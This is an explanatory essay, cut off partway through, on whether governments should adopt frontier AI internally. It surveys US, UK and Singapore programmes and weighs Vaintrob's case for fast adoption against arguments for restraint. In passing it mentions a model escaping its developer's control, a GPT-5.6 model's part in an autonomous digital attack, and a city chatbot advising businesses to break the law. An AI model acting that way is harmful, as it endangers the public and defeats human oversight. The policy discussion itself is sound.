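# Should governments adopt frontier AI internally to keep up with private labs?

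## What it means for a government to adopt frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the tools that companies build on them. A government that bought the best system of 2024 and has not upgraded since no longer has frontier AI. Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to write, summarise, answer questions and produce software. Many now also work as agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer, such as opening files or filling in forms, without a person prompting each one. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop the leading models, and governments mostly buy from them.

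Adoption means using AI in a government's own work, not regulating or subsidising AI companies. Some writers and officials argue that governments must adopt frontier AI quickly or lose the ability to govern a society and an industry that already use it. Others want restraint because of what a state can do with such tools, and still others want public-sector expertise in place before agencies buy anything.

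That argument concerns both state capacity and oversight. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, such as paying pensions on time or deciding planning applications within the legal time limit. Oversight here means finding out what AI companies and their systems do, judging it, and acting on that judgement. A benefits office that uses a language model to clear its backlog has gained state capacity, but it has learned nothing about the model OpenAI will release next.

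### Three depths of adoption

The shallowest form of adoption gives officials a chat assistant that drafts, summarises and searches on request. Jamison reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (2026) that more than 70 percent of staff at the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, use at least one language model. They can choose among ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. One employee uses AI to sort thousands of pages of training material while the agency merges 119 personnel systems into one. Officials decide what to ask and what to do with the answers, and the office's procedures do not change.

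Changing a workflow goes further, because the agency reorganises a task around the model. The UK government has done this for public consultations, in which ministries ask people for their views on a proposal. *Building better government*, a web page of the government's Incubator for AI, estimates that central government receives around 23 million individual answers a year, and that analysing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days and costs about £20 million. The Incubator built a tool called Consult, which groups the answers into themes and assigns each answer to them. Officials then review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard instead of categorising every answer themselves, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explained in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation*.

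In an automated process, software performs the task and people deal with what it finds. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) is automating penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a computer system to find its weak points before a criminal does. GovTech's chief executive said a single manual test can take a couple of months, as reported in The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The agency has used automated tools since January 2026 and is developing one for about 2,000 systems that hold citizens' data, which it hopes to test continuously instead of once a year.

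How deeply a government integrates AI into its work is a poor guide to the danger. An official who uses a chatbot to help decide asylum claims may create more risk than an automated search for software faults. US federal policy therefore classes a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies must document their testing, monitoring and routes of appeal for such uses, as Brookings explained in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

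### Three lags

People who say government is behind on AI may mean any of three things, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The lag in use is how far agencies trail private organisations in using AI products that are on sale. A bank and a ministry can buy the same product, but the ministry must first go through procurement, the government's process for buying goods and services, and a security review. In the United States, the federal programme FedRAMP approves the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Agencies then issue their own authority to operate. Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that an official at the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer, described this process as taking months. Faster purchasing and security approval, with time for staff to learn the tools, could close this lag.

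The lag in access is the gap between the strongest models inside the labs and the models a government can use or test. Labs hold models they have not released, and procurement reform cannot give a government access to models that are not for sale. Government editions can add further delay. According to Kelley's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT in August 2026, weeks after one of them had played a part in an autonomous digital attack. Agreements with the labs, or laws that bind them, could close this lag by letting public staff test or use models before release.

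The lag in expertise is how far public staff trail lab staff in understanding how developers train a model, where it tends to fail and what a good test score means. Brookings found that just under 3 percent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the US government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Even for ordinary use, staff need more than a licence. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, an account of AI training for 250,000 public servants, reports that workers need help to see how AI fits their jobs, to learn the tools and to know what the rules allow. They need much more expertise to judge a lab's safety claims. Governments could close this lag by hiring specialists, paying them enough to stay, and training existing staff.

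A government can close one of these gaps without closing the others. The Pentagon gave language models to more than half its personnel within a year, but this did not let it see the models that labs had yet to release. A testing institute may examine a model before release while most civil servants in the same country have no AI assistant. A lag in use is therefore weak evidence about oversight, which depends much more on access and expertise. Daily use may build some expertise, though the two camps disagree about how much.

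### Who does what

US policy on adoption has changed less than the politics around it. In 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to inventory their uses of AI, and by 2025 the list had passed 3,600 entries. President Biden's order of October 2023 added risk assessments, reporting duties for systems that affect rights or safety, and a hiring drive. Trump revoked that order in 2025 but, according to Brookings, kept many of its structures, including the chief AI officers. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 pressed agencies to adopt AI faster, simplify purchasing and work more closely with companies. Officials and academics at a Georgetown University discussion in December 2024 had expected about this much continuity, "in substance, if not in terminology", according to *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman et al., 2025).

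Six public bodies come up repeatedly in the debate.

- The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the whole US government, GSA oversees more than $110 billion of them through federal contracts, and it also runs FedRAMP.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, writes the memoranda that tell agencies how to buy, use and report AI.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian federal networks and the country's critical infrastructure against attack.
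- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence systems, and it belongs to a federal taskforce on AI's national security risks that, according to NIST, the US standards institute, drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026) is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and, in the words of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, "industry's primary point of contact" for such tests, though its officials now also report informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed.
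- The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the UK government.

### What governments already run

The GSA has two AI programmes with confusingly similar purposes. OneGov is a set of purchase deals, and USAi is a website where officials log in to use AI models.

Under OneGov, which GSA started in April 2025, the agency negotiates one set of terms with a technology company, and every federal agency can buy on them. The AI deals cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. GSA announced that OpenAI's current deal gives a 50 percent discount for 27 months from October 2026. Anthropic's gives 40 percent with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Both replaced introductory offers at nominal prices. Google was still offering Gemini at 47 cents per agency, until mid-November. The deals don't show how many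 organisations use the tools. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic, a seller, which reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude. That total overstates OneGov's effect, because state and local bodies gained the OneGov discount only with the October agreement.

GSA's USAi platform opened in August 2025. Officials can use it to chat with a model, generate code or summarise documents, and their agencies can compare several companies' models before buying any. In late 2025 it carried models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025). In MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described it as a baseline for agencies, many of which have only one or two big cloud suppliers, which limits the models they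 can reach. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. An agency with a dozen users counts the same in these figures as one with thousands of daily users. Since September, agencies have had to pay for USAi.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is far larger. The Defense Department launched it in December 2025 for some 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It initially offered only Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Officials had also promised Claude, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose, and the dispute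 went to court. The platform's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified data, and the department plans to extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

Pentagon officials have given two user counts for GenAI.mil that appear to conflict. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, about half a million of them "pretty much every day", according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Two days later, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported the higher count. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform, so the first figure was probably out of date or the second counted something other than individual people. Either way, use has grown steeply. Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people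 in the department were using any generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration.

Britain, by contrast, wrote much of its own software. In January 2025 DSIT announced Humphrey, a package of tools for civil servants, according to Digital Health's *‘Humphrey’ AI tool launched to streamline NHS and public services* (2025). The Incubator for AI, a team the government set up in late 2023, built the package. The team has about 60 people, according to Wani's *How to build an AI team in government* (2026). Besides Consult, the package includes Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings, Lex, which searches legislation, and Parlex, which searches the record of Parliament. The tools use bought-in models. Consult, Lex and Parlex ran on OpenAI's GPT models in June 2025, according to News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*.

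Humphrey is a package of tools with no single user count. Parlex has more than 700 active users, and a trial of Minute involved 400 people in 22 local authorities, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, part of the government's digital roadmap. Redbox, the general chat assistant, reached more than 6,000 users. The Incubator retired it in 2025 because departments could by then get Copilot and Gemini. The Department for Business and Trade had already developed its own version from the Redbox code, which it kept and now calls DBT Assist, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026).

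Singapore has kept its home-built assistant, Pair, which Open Government Products, a public software team, has run since 2023. Officers can use it for free on their government devices. Pair Chat used the same underlying models as ChatGPT in 2024, according to the Singapore Government Developer Portal's *Features & Roadmap*. Open Government Products' *Pair* (2026) lists 94,559 monthly users in the latest quarter with published figures, 4 percent fewer than in the quarter before. That is a little over three in five of Singapore's public officers, who number about 150,000. Eight people worked on the product. The team says most officers use AI only for basic tasks such as searching and rewriting.

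## The case for fast adoption

Most official arguments for adopting AI are about efficiency. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration argued that agencies would serve the public better with AI, and it told them to give frontier language models and training to all staff whose work could benefit. It also argued that the armed forces must adopt AI to keep their lead over other countries. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, has urged the government since 2024 to redesign public services around AI.

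Efficiency alone is a poor reason to hurry. If AI makes a licensing office cheaper to run, a year's delay costs the public a year of savings, but the office can still adopt it the year after. Anyone who thinks delay is dangerous has to show that waiting makes a government lose something it can't easily get back. Vaintrob (2025) tried to show this for the US federal government in *The AI Adoption Gap*. The research organisation Forethought published the essay in April 2025, before most of the programmes that now give federal staff access to AI.

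### Why the gap might widen

The argument starts from two claims. Federal agencies use AI less than the private sector does, and they will fall further behind.

The evidence for the first claim was suggestive rather than strong. In the notes to *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob cites a late-2024 survey of 839 IT decision-makers in government, education, healthcare and non-profits, of whom 12 percent said their organisation had adopted generative AI. A separate survey found that more than 28 percent of American adults used it for work. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second can include the many people who use chatbots at work without their employer's approval.

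The argument depends more on the second claim. Vaintrob expects the old obstacles to persist: too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, ageing computer systems, and officials who risk blame if a new tool fails and gain little if it works. AI also needs well-organised data, and much government data is sensitive, scattered or still on paper. Companies that are slow to adopt AI lose business to competitors, while those that use it well earn money and experience, which make the next system easier to adopt. Agents may be especially hard to deploy in government. And if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays a year behind will face a growing gap in capability.

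Vaintrob named three things that could stop the gap from widening: a plateau in AI progress, direct government control of AI development, or a decision to make adoption a top national priority. The third has partly happened. Brookings found in April 2026 that federal adoption had sped up in recent years, although a few large agencies account for much of the use.

### The arithmetic of a fixed delay

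Whether a fixed delay produces a growing gap depends on the pace of AI progress. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a scale that gives each model a single score based on nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The points lie close to a straight line, which Epoch fitted to the 13 models that set a record on release, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. On a straight line the sum is simple:

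gap in points = points gained per year × delay in years

A body twelve months behind is therefore 14 points behind, and one six months behind is 7 points behind. If progress is steady, these gaps stay the same even as both bodies move to better models, so this part of Vaintrob's argument holds only if progress speeds up.

If the pace doubles to 28 points a year, the same twelve-month delay leads to a 28-point gap after a year. Six months after the change, the frontier has gained 14 points while the lagging body, still working through the previous year's models, has gained 7, so the gap is 21 points. After the full year, the gap stops growing unless the pace rises again.

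Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the best score rose by about 6 points a year, so a year's delay left a government less than half as far behind as it would now. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 report from Epoch AI, drew on four measures of capability and found signs that the pace had increased. The pace could change again, and a modest change could go unnoticed for some time because the forecast range is wide even on the existing trend. Epoch AI gave a 90 percent range of 165 to 175 points for a new record at the start of December 2026.

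The calculation makes some large assumptions. It treats every point as equally useful, but an official who summarises letters gains little from a model that is better at advanced mathematics, while a network defender may be badly hurt if an attacker's model is slightly stronger. It also treats delay as constant, but an agency that buys the best model every two years is level with the frontier on the day of purchase and 28 points behind just before the next purchase. For some agencies the delay is already short. The government version of GPT-5.6 came out within two months of the models' release on 9 July 2026, a delay worth about two points at most.

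The index also measures models rather than the organisations that use them, so a ministry that buys the newest model without changing how it works has no gap by this measure. Most of Vaintrob's case for a widening gap is about the delay getting longer as companies learn to reorganise their work around AI and agencies don't, and no index measures that delay.

### Three reasons not to wait

Vaintrob first argues that if the gap widens, the government will be unable to cope with crises caused by AI. Automated systems might interact in ways that disrupt the economy, or a company left to regulate itself might release a model that nobody can control. Such problems would be technically difficult and might arrive quickly. Vaintrob compares them to the 2008 financial crisis, which happened partly because finance grew more complex and regulators failed to keep up.

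AI could help particular agencies respond to an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could monitor compliance automatically, and the cybersecurity agency CISA could test for weaknesses continuously. But agencies can't put such systems in place during the emergency, because they first have to hire and vet specialists, train everyone else and update sensitive computer systems.

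Government offices could also struggle with ordinary paperwork. A blog post, *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, argues that governments hold down demand by making their procedures so complicated that many applicants have to pay for professional help. Once anyone can use AI to fill in the forms, more people will apply, and an office without AI will have to process the extra applications by hand. The post contains no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect permit offices and benefits agencies that have nothing to do with AI policy.

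Vaintrob's second reason is that AI could change who holds power. Groups that use AI well may grow rich and influential, in part through AI-assisted lobbying. AI companies could use their position as suppliers to escape oversight or steer policy, especially if agencies lack staff who can compare products or run a system themselves. Power could also shift inside the government. An agency that adopts AI early can handle more work, so it may gradually take over other agencies' responsibilities without anyone planning it.

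A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Adoption Gap* asked for a comparison with lobbying and advocacy groups instead of private industry. That is the relevant comparison for this second reason, because a trade association that can draft a thousand tailored submissions overnight might threaten Congress in a way that a supermarket chain with excellent AI doesn't. Vaintrob gives no figures on AI adoption by such groups.

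The third reason is that a government which waits may end up adopting AI in a rush. Vaintrob expects that pressure to automate will keep building until a crisis or a change of political mood releases it. Agencies would then cut corners on testing and security while adopting systems that are more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than today's. They might also have fewer companies to buy from, and so less bargaining power. An agency that starts early can build up expertise and make its mistakes on a small scale. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting team of 2025, has already shown some of this haste. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) complains that DOGE avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements.

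One online reader of Vaintrob's essay objected that it offered speculation rather than evidence that gradual adoption is safer. Vaintrob welcomed more analysis but was more confident about this point than about most others in the essay. The argument depends on the rush to adopt AI happening anyway. If it never happens, an agency that waited will have lost some efficiency but avoided the faults of the early products. The essay also concedes that steady adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks, or lead them to want more automation than they can safely handle. In that case, an early start would cause the rush that Vaintrob wants to prevent.

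### Which agencies should go first

Vaintrob does not want faster adoption everywhere, however, and calls the choice between faster and slower "both oversimplified and impractical". Nobody can set the pace for the whole federal government. A general push for speed could override important safety measures for trivial gains, and general restrictions could block valuable and fairly safe uses. Vaintrob would judge each measure individually and start with those that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and organizing government data. Safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because overstretched agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when safeguards are most needed.

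Only key agencies would get a deliberate push. On the civilian side the essay's list includes:

- the White House budget office (OMB) and DOGE, which coordinated government resources when Vaintrob wrote
- the standards institute NIST, CISA and the Bureau of Industry and Security, for their work on AI security
- the National Security Council and the National Economic Council
- the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Energy Department with its national laboratories, because they manage important infrastructure or can track how AI spreads
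- the State Department, for intelligence analysis, negotiation and the enforcement of treaties.

The list includes no court, congressional committee or inspector general. The omission is odd given the concern about the balance of power within government, although Vaintrob does imagine AI tools that would report waste and corruption to Congress.

Vaintrob also wants plans in case federal adoption goes wrong. If it stays slow, independent auditors could take on some of the government's work, and countries such as Britain or the Netherlands could set up institutions to govern AI. If it is rushed, agencies could borrow experts from standby teams and use tools that outsiders had prepared for them. Commenters on *The AI Adoption Gap* were sceptical of the outside tools, because an agency would still have to approve them, buy them and train its staff during the crisis, which might take as long as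 building its own. Standby teams would avoid similar delays only if agencies vetted the members and signed the agreements beforehand. The commenters also complained that the essay often says what "we should" do without saying who "we" are.

### A state neither too weak nor too strong

Vaintrob's fear of a government too weak to act has a basis in political theory. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor". On this view, liberty survives only where the powers of the state and society roughly balance. A state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan", and one strong enough to suppress society is a "despotic Leviathan". The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

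*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the terms by tracing the power of state and society in twelve countries over time. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends up low on both, and China leaves the corridor for state dominance after 1949. Chile leaves with the coup of 1973 and moves back toward it after 1990, while Britain and the United States stay inside. The language models were very likely trained on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, so their agreement with the theory is a weak test of it.

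AI could leave a state with too much power or too little. It makes people easier to watch and rules cheaper to enforce, and Bullock and colleagues worry about a state that enforces every rule perfectly. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police can overlook the habit in a person, but the software made every instance visible to the regulator. AI might also spread faster among individuals, companies and criminals than among public bodies. The state would then lose the ability to govern them, and eventually its legitimacy. Bullock warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors could "run circles around the government" if it integrates AI too slowly.

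This supports adoption, but not speed for its own sake. If liberty depends on balance, then when a state gains power from AI, its courts, legislatures and citizens need to gain power too. Bullock and colleagues therefore want privacy technology, AI systems that people can inspect, and officials who share decisions with the machines. One of Vaintrob's online critics similarly argued that governments often act against their own people, so making them more capable is not purely good. Vaintrob agreed, but thought that having practically no governance of AI would be worse.

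The theory can't show how close a particular country is to the edge, or whether a given amount of AI would steady it or push it over. Bullock and colleagues also write mainly about artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their argument is much more relevant to whether a government should let such systems take over whole functions than to whether officials should use a chat assistant to summarise documents.

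### From using AI to governing well

Every version of this case assumes that a government that uses AI will govern better. Bullock and colleagues themselves report a counterexample. A tax department's model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in dealing with them because it had no clear process for tracking the model's warnings and acting on them, a problem that a better model would not have fixed.

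In a comparison of countries, *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) finds that stronger digital administration does not appear to reduce the scale of AI failures once they have become publicly visible. This is weak evidence, since digital administration is much broader than frontier AI and the public sees only some failures. The paper itself treats its statistics as a check on whether its theory is plausible, not as proof. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that capability turns into good government more or less automatically, and so does the history of earlier technology. Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, told a Senate committee that leaders had treated the digital revolution as a purchasing problem, writing elaborate buying procedures when they should have hired people who understood it.

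Vaintrob's first reason also mainly supports adoption in a few agencies. If the danger is an AI-assisted attack on the power grid or a model that escapes its developer's control, the agencies that defend networks and test models need the best AI available and people who know how to use it. Giving every federal employee a chatbot does very little about either danger, so the Action Plan's instruction to equip everyone who could benefit has to be justified by efficiency. The better arguments for going beyond a few agencies are the surge of AI-written applications, which would strain ordinary offices most, and the hope that learning slowly now will prevent rushed adoption later.

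Some of Vaintrob's critics doubted that competence was the problem. One argued that governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling, and gave the example of California's SB 1047, a safety bill they considered written well enough, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Vaintrob replied that good regulation needs both willingness and competence, that the United States is not on course to have the competence, and that nobody knows how willing it will be. A law that requires companies to test their models, for instance, achieves little if officials can't tell when a company has broken it. Another reader thought competence might create willingness, because people who expect the government to botch regulation tend to oppose it. The first critic thought this would happen far too slowly. Vaintrob's argument is the stronger one on enforcement, but enforcement requires competence from only a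 fairly small number of testers and inspectors.

The same critic feared that officials who depend on AI would hesitate to restrict it, since doing so would make their own work harder. Vaintrob answered that companies would have even more influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or only one supplier. That is a good argument for hiring experts and using several suppliers, but a weaker one for adoption, because an agency can adopt AI widely without doing either.

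Another objection is that government contracts give AI companies revenue, which could help them build dangerous systems sooner. Vaintrob expects the effect to be small, because private customers and investors supply most of the money. The critic also asked why the government's own use of AI would matter once AI was powerful enough to threaten human survival. Vaintrob answered that governments have useful work to do before that point, and that weaker AI tools will help them do it. How much this helps the case for fast adoption depends on how long that period lasts, and on whether the agencies responsible for that work can get the tools and learn to use them in time.

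## The case for restraint

Most writers who argue for restraint accept AI in government for narrow tasks, but they want proof that a system works and a way to challenge it before an agency uses it in decisions about anyone's liberty, income or vote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, told Congress in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) that governments must not adopt powerful new technologies without strong safeguards for constitutional rights. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, has warned that public services may deploy AI faster than the country can evaluate or govern it, according to Horton's *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

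The case for restraint rests on five arguments, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

### Mistakes with the force of law

A shop whose chatbot gives wrong answers loses customers, but a benefits office that makes similar mistakes can leave a family unable to pay the rent, with no other office to turn to. Governments can also tax people, detain them and deport them. Bryant (2026) argued in *AI Use in the Criminal Justice and Immigration Systems Requires Strong Safeguards*, an article for the Vera Institute of Justice, that the stakes in criminal justice are much too high for experimental tools. People wrongly prevented from voting can't get their vote back after polling day, and Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) warned in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* that AI without proper safeguards can disenfranchise voters.

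Automation also multiplies errors, because a faulty model can repeat a mistake in every file, while a careless caseworker harms only the people on one caseload. Rushing untested AI into government would therefore speed up large-scale harm, as Chen (2025) argued in *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* describes a case in which denials of benefit applications rose by 50 percent. The remaining staff had to correct the mistakes, and many of them burned out and left. Critics also cite Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although neither involved a large language model.

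The usual safeguard is an official who checks the output. Guariglia expects many such checks to fail because officials short of time or interest will approve whatever the system recommends. Secrecy makes the errors harder to find. Companies keep their training data and methods confidential, security agencies classify how they use the products, and a person harmed by the system may not be able to see either. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Patel (2023) reported little public evidence that many of the security agencies' AI tools worked and considerable evidence of their risks. That judgement predates most of the current tools, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to update.

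Officials make mistakes without AI too, and waiting months for a decision can harm a claimant as much as a wrong refusal. So this argument can't rule out AI where an agency has shown that the system makes fewer errors than staff do, or errors that are easier to correct, but it does put the burden of proof on the agency. The argument is weak against uses that don't lead to decisions about people, such as sorting training material.

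### What the next government inherits

People's privacy used to depend partly on how much work it took to watch them. Following one person took many hours, and nobody could reconstruct where that person had been the year before. Guariglia argues that AI removes this protection by combining data that agencies already hold or can buy. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its posts and the location of a phone during services. A government might build such a system and use it only to find terrorists, but it can't choose who will run the system after the next election.

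Rules for government AI are easier to change than the systems themselves. UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, asked President Biden to close a loophole that could allow misuse in immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *DHS crashes into Trump's AI in government roadmap* (2025). After Trump took office, the group's policy director, Laura MacCleery, said the country was nearing a point where "guardrails on paper mean very little". In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era national security directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards with a memorandum that tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new safeguards also apply to any systems those agencies acquired under the old ones.

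Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government*, draw the opposite lesson from a change of government. They think Elon Musk's vision for the cost-cutting team had more to do with consolidating power than with benefiting the public, but that a different administration could put the same technology to good use. Both sides are right that the tools can serve either kind of government, so the case for restraint depends on how much time and effort an existing system would save a bad government. A chat assistant would save almost none, since a new administration could buy one within weeks. A system that links tax, health and immigration records, with staff already trained to search it, could save years.

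A government that abstains from frontier AI doesn't bind its successor. Only a law can do that, and only until a legislature repeals it or officials ignore it. The EFF therefore asks Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it had not become law when Guariglia testified in 2026.

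### Systems that are hard to drop

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has written that governments are "stickier" than companies, because they find it much harder to get rid of processes and rules that no longer make sense. He was writing about AI regulation and government AI projects, and wanted governments to keep their options open while so much about the technology remained unknown, but the point also applies to adoption. If an agency automates its casework and doesn't replace the caseworkers who leave, the finance ministry will count the saving and cut the next budget. If the system then turns out to be bad, the agency will lack both the money to hire caseworkers again and people who know the job. A company with a bad system would lose customers until it fixed the problem, but a benefits agency is under less pressure because its claimants can't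 go elsewhere.

Governments can commit to AI on very little evidence. In Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a single productivity estimate can help to "lock in technology choices for years to come" and reshape plans for thousands of civil servants. Depending on one supplier can make those choices even harder to reverse.

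Britain's experience with Redbox, a government AI assistant, suggests that AI is harder to give up the more deeply an agency has adopted it. The Incubator for AI retired Redbox once departments could get commercial assistants, so governments can drop a product. The departments kept using AI assistants, but they could have stopped fairly easily because officials still knew how to write their own briefings. It would be far harder to give up an automated process after the staff who used to do the work had left.

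Agencies' reluctance to replace systems is also an argument for change, because they hold on to bad old systems as stubbornly as they would to bad new ones. A department that runs on forty-year-old software is already locked in. Karnofsky's point supports reversible adoption, with short contracts and enough trained staff to do the work by hand if the software fails.

### Public money and the pace of development

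Some people oppose government adoption because they fear advanced AI and think the contracts could bring it sooner. Vaintrob also sees a risk that other countries will take American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Karnofsky worried that governments think too much about beating rivals and too little about dangers all countries share, and advised them not to expand research that makes AI more capable.

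If government demand speeds up AI, it does so mainly through the armed forces. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 472 in 2022. The Defense Department accounts for $90 billion of the spending, compared with $197 million for the Commerce Department and $138 million for Health and Human Services. Much of the total probably has nothing to do with frontier models, since the count starts before ChatGPT existed, but civilian agencies still account for a tiny share of it. Denying chatbots to the human resources agency would do nothing measurable to slow the labs, especially at OneGov's discounted prices.

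The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more concerned about governments' political support for AI companies than about the companies' sales to them. *A Roadmap for Action*, a chapter of the institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that the companies have used economic forecasts based on little evidence to persuade public bodies that large-scale AI deserves exceptional support and investment. A government that relies on the companies' products might well be easier to persuade. But the chapter's main example is tax breaks for data centres, which states and towns can grant without using any AI themselves.

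### Slow uptake as a protection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument for restraint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They think this slowness is partly a safety mechanism where errors are dangerous.

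They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that informs decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods, with few variables and results that people could interpret. None used the kind of model that underlies ChatGPT. A major reason, in their view, is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. They cite a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already recognized the condition.

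Narayanan and Kapoor expect two forces to preserve this caution. Regulators demand evidence before they allow risky uses, and companies that get safety wrong lose ground to competitors. Cruise, for example, fell behind Waymo in self-driving cars after regulators revoked its licence. Neither force works as well on a government. A careless immigration service has no competitor to lose ground to, and an administration that wants faster adoption can also relax the rules on it, as the June 2026 memorandum shows. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it offers no reassurance about the part of government that spends the most. Their account of why slow adoption protects people is convincing, but in government, someone has to decide to adopt AI slowly.

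Narayanan and Kapoor don't want agencies to be slow everywhere, though. Moving too fast costs public trust, they write, as when a New York City chatbot told businesses to break the law. It can even set adoption back. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that linking AI to job cuts made it harder for agencies to adopt. Moving too slowly may leave basic public functions to less accountable private firms. People already ask commercial chatbots about tax and welfare rules because governments offer few similar services. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American state's approach to such risks "overly cautious", a view few at the EFF or AI Now would share.

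### Which uses they would allow

The groups differ on which uses they oppose. The EFF opposes any use of generative AI for mass surveillance, and it sees a serious threat to privacy in a general-purpose model that gathers everything known about a citizen. It is much less worried about a specialised model that makes a website accessible to blind people or looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Guariglia wants agencies to disclose the software flaws they find so that companies can fix them, instead of keeping the flaws secret for use in espionage.

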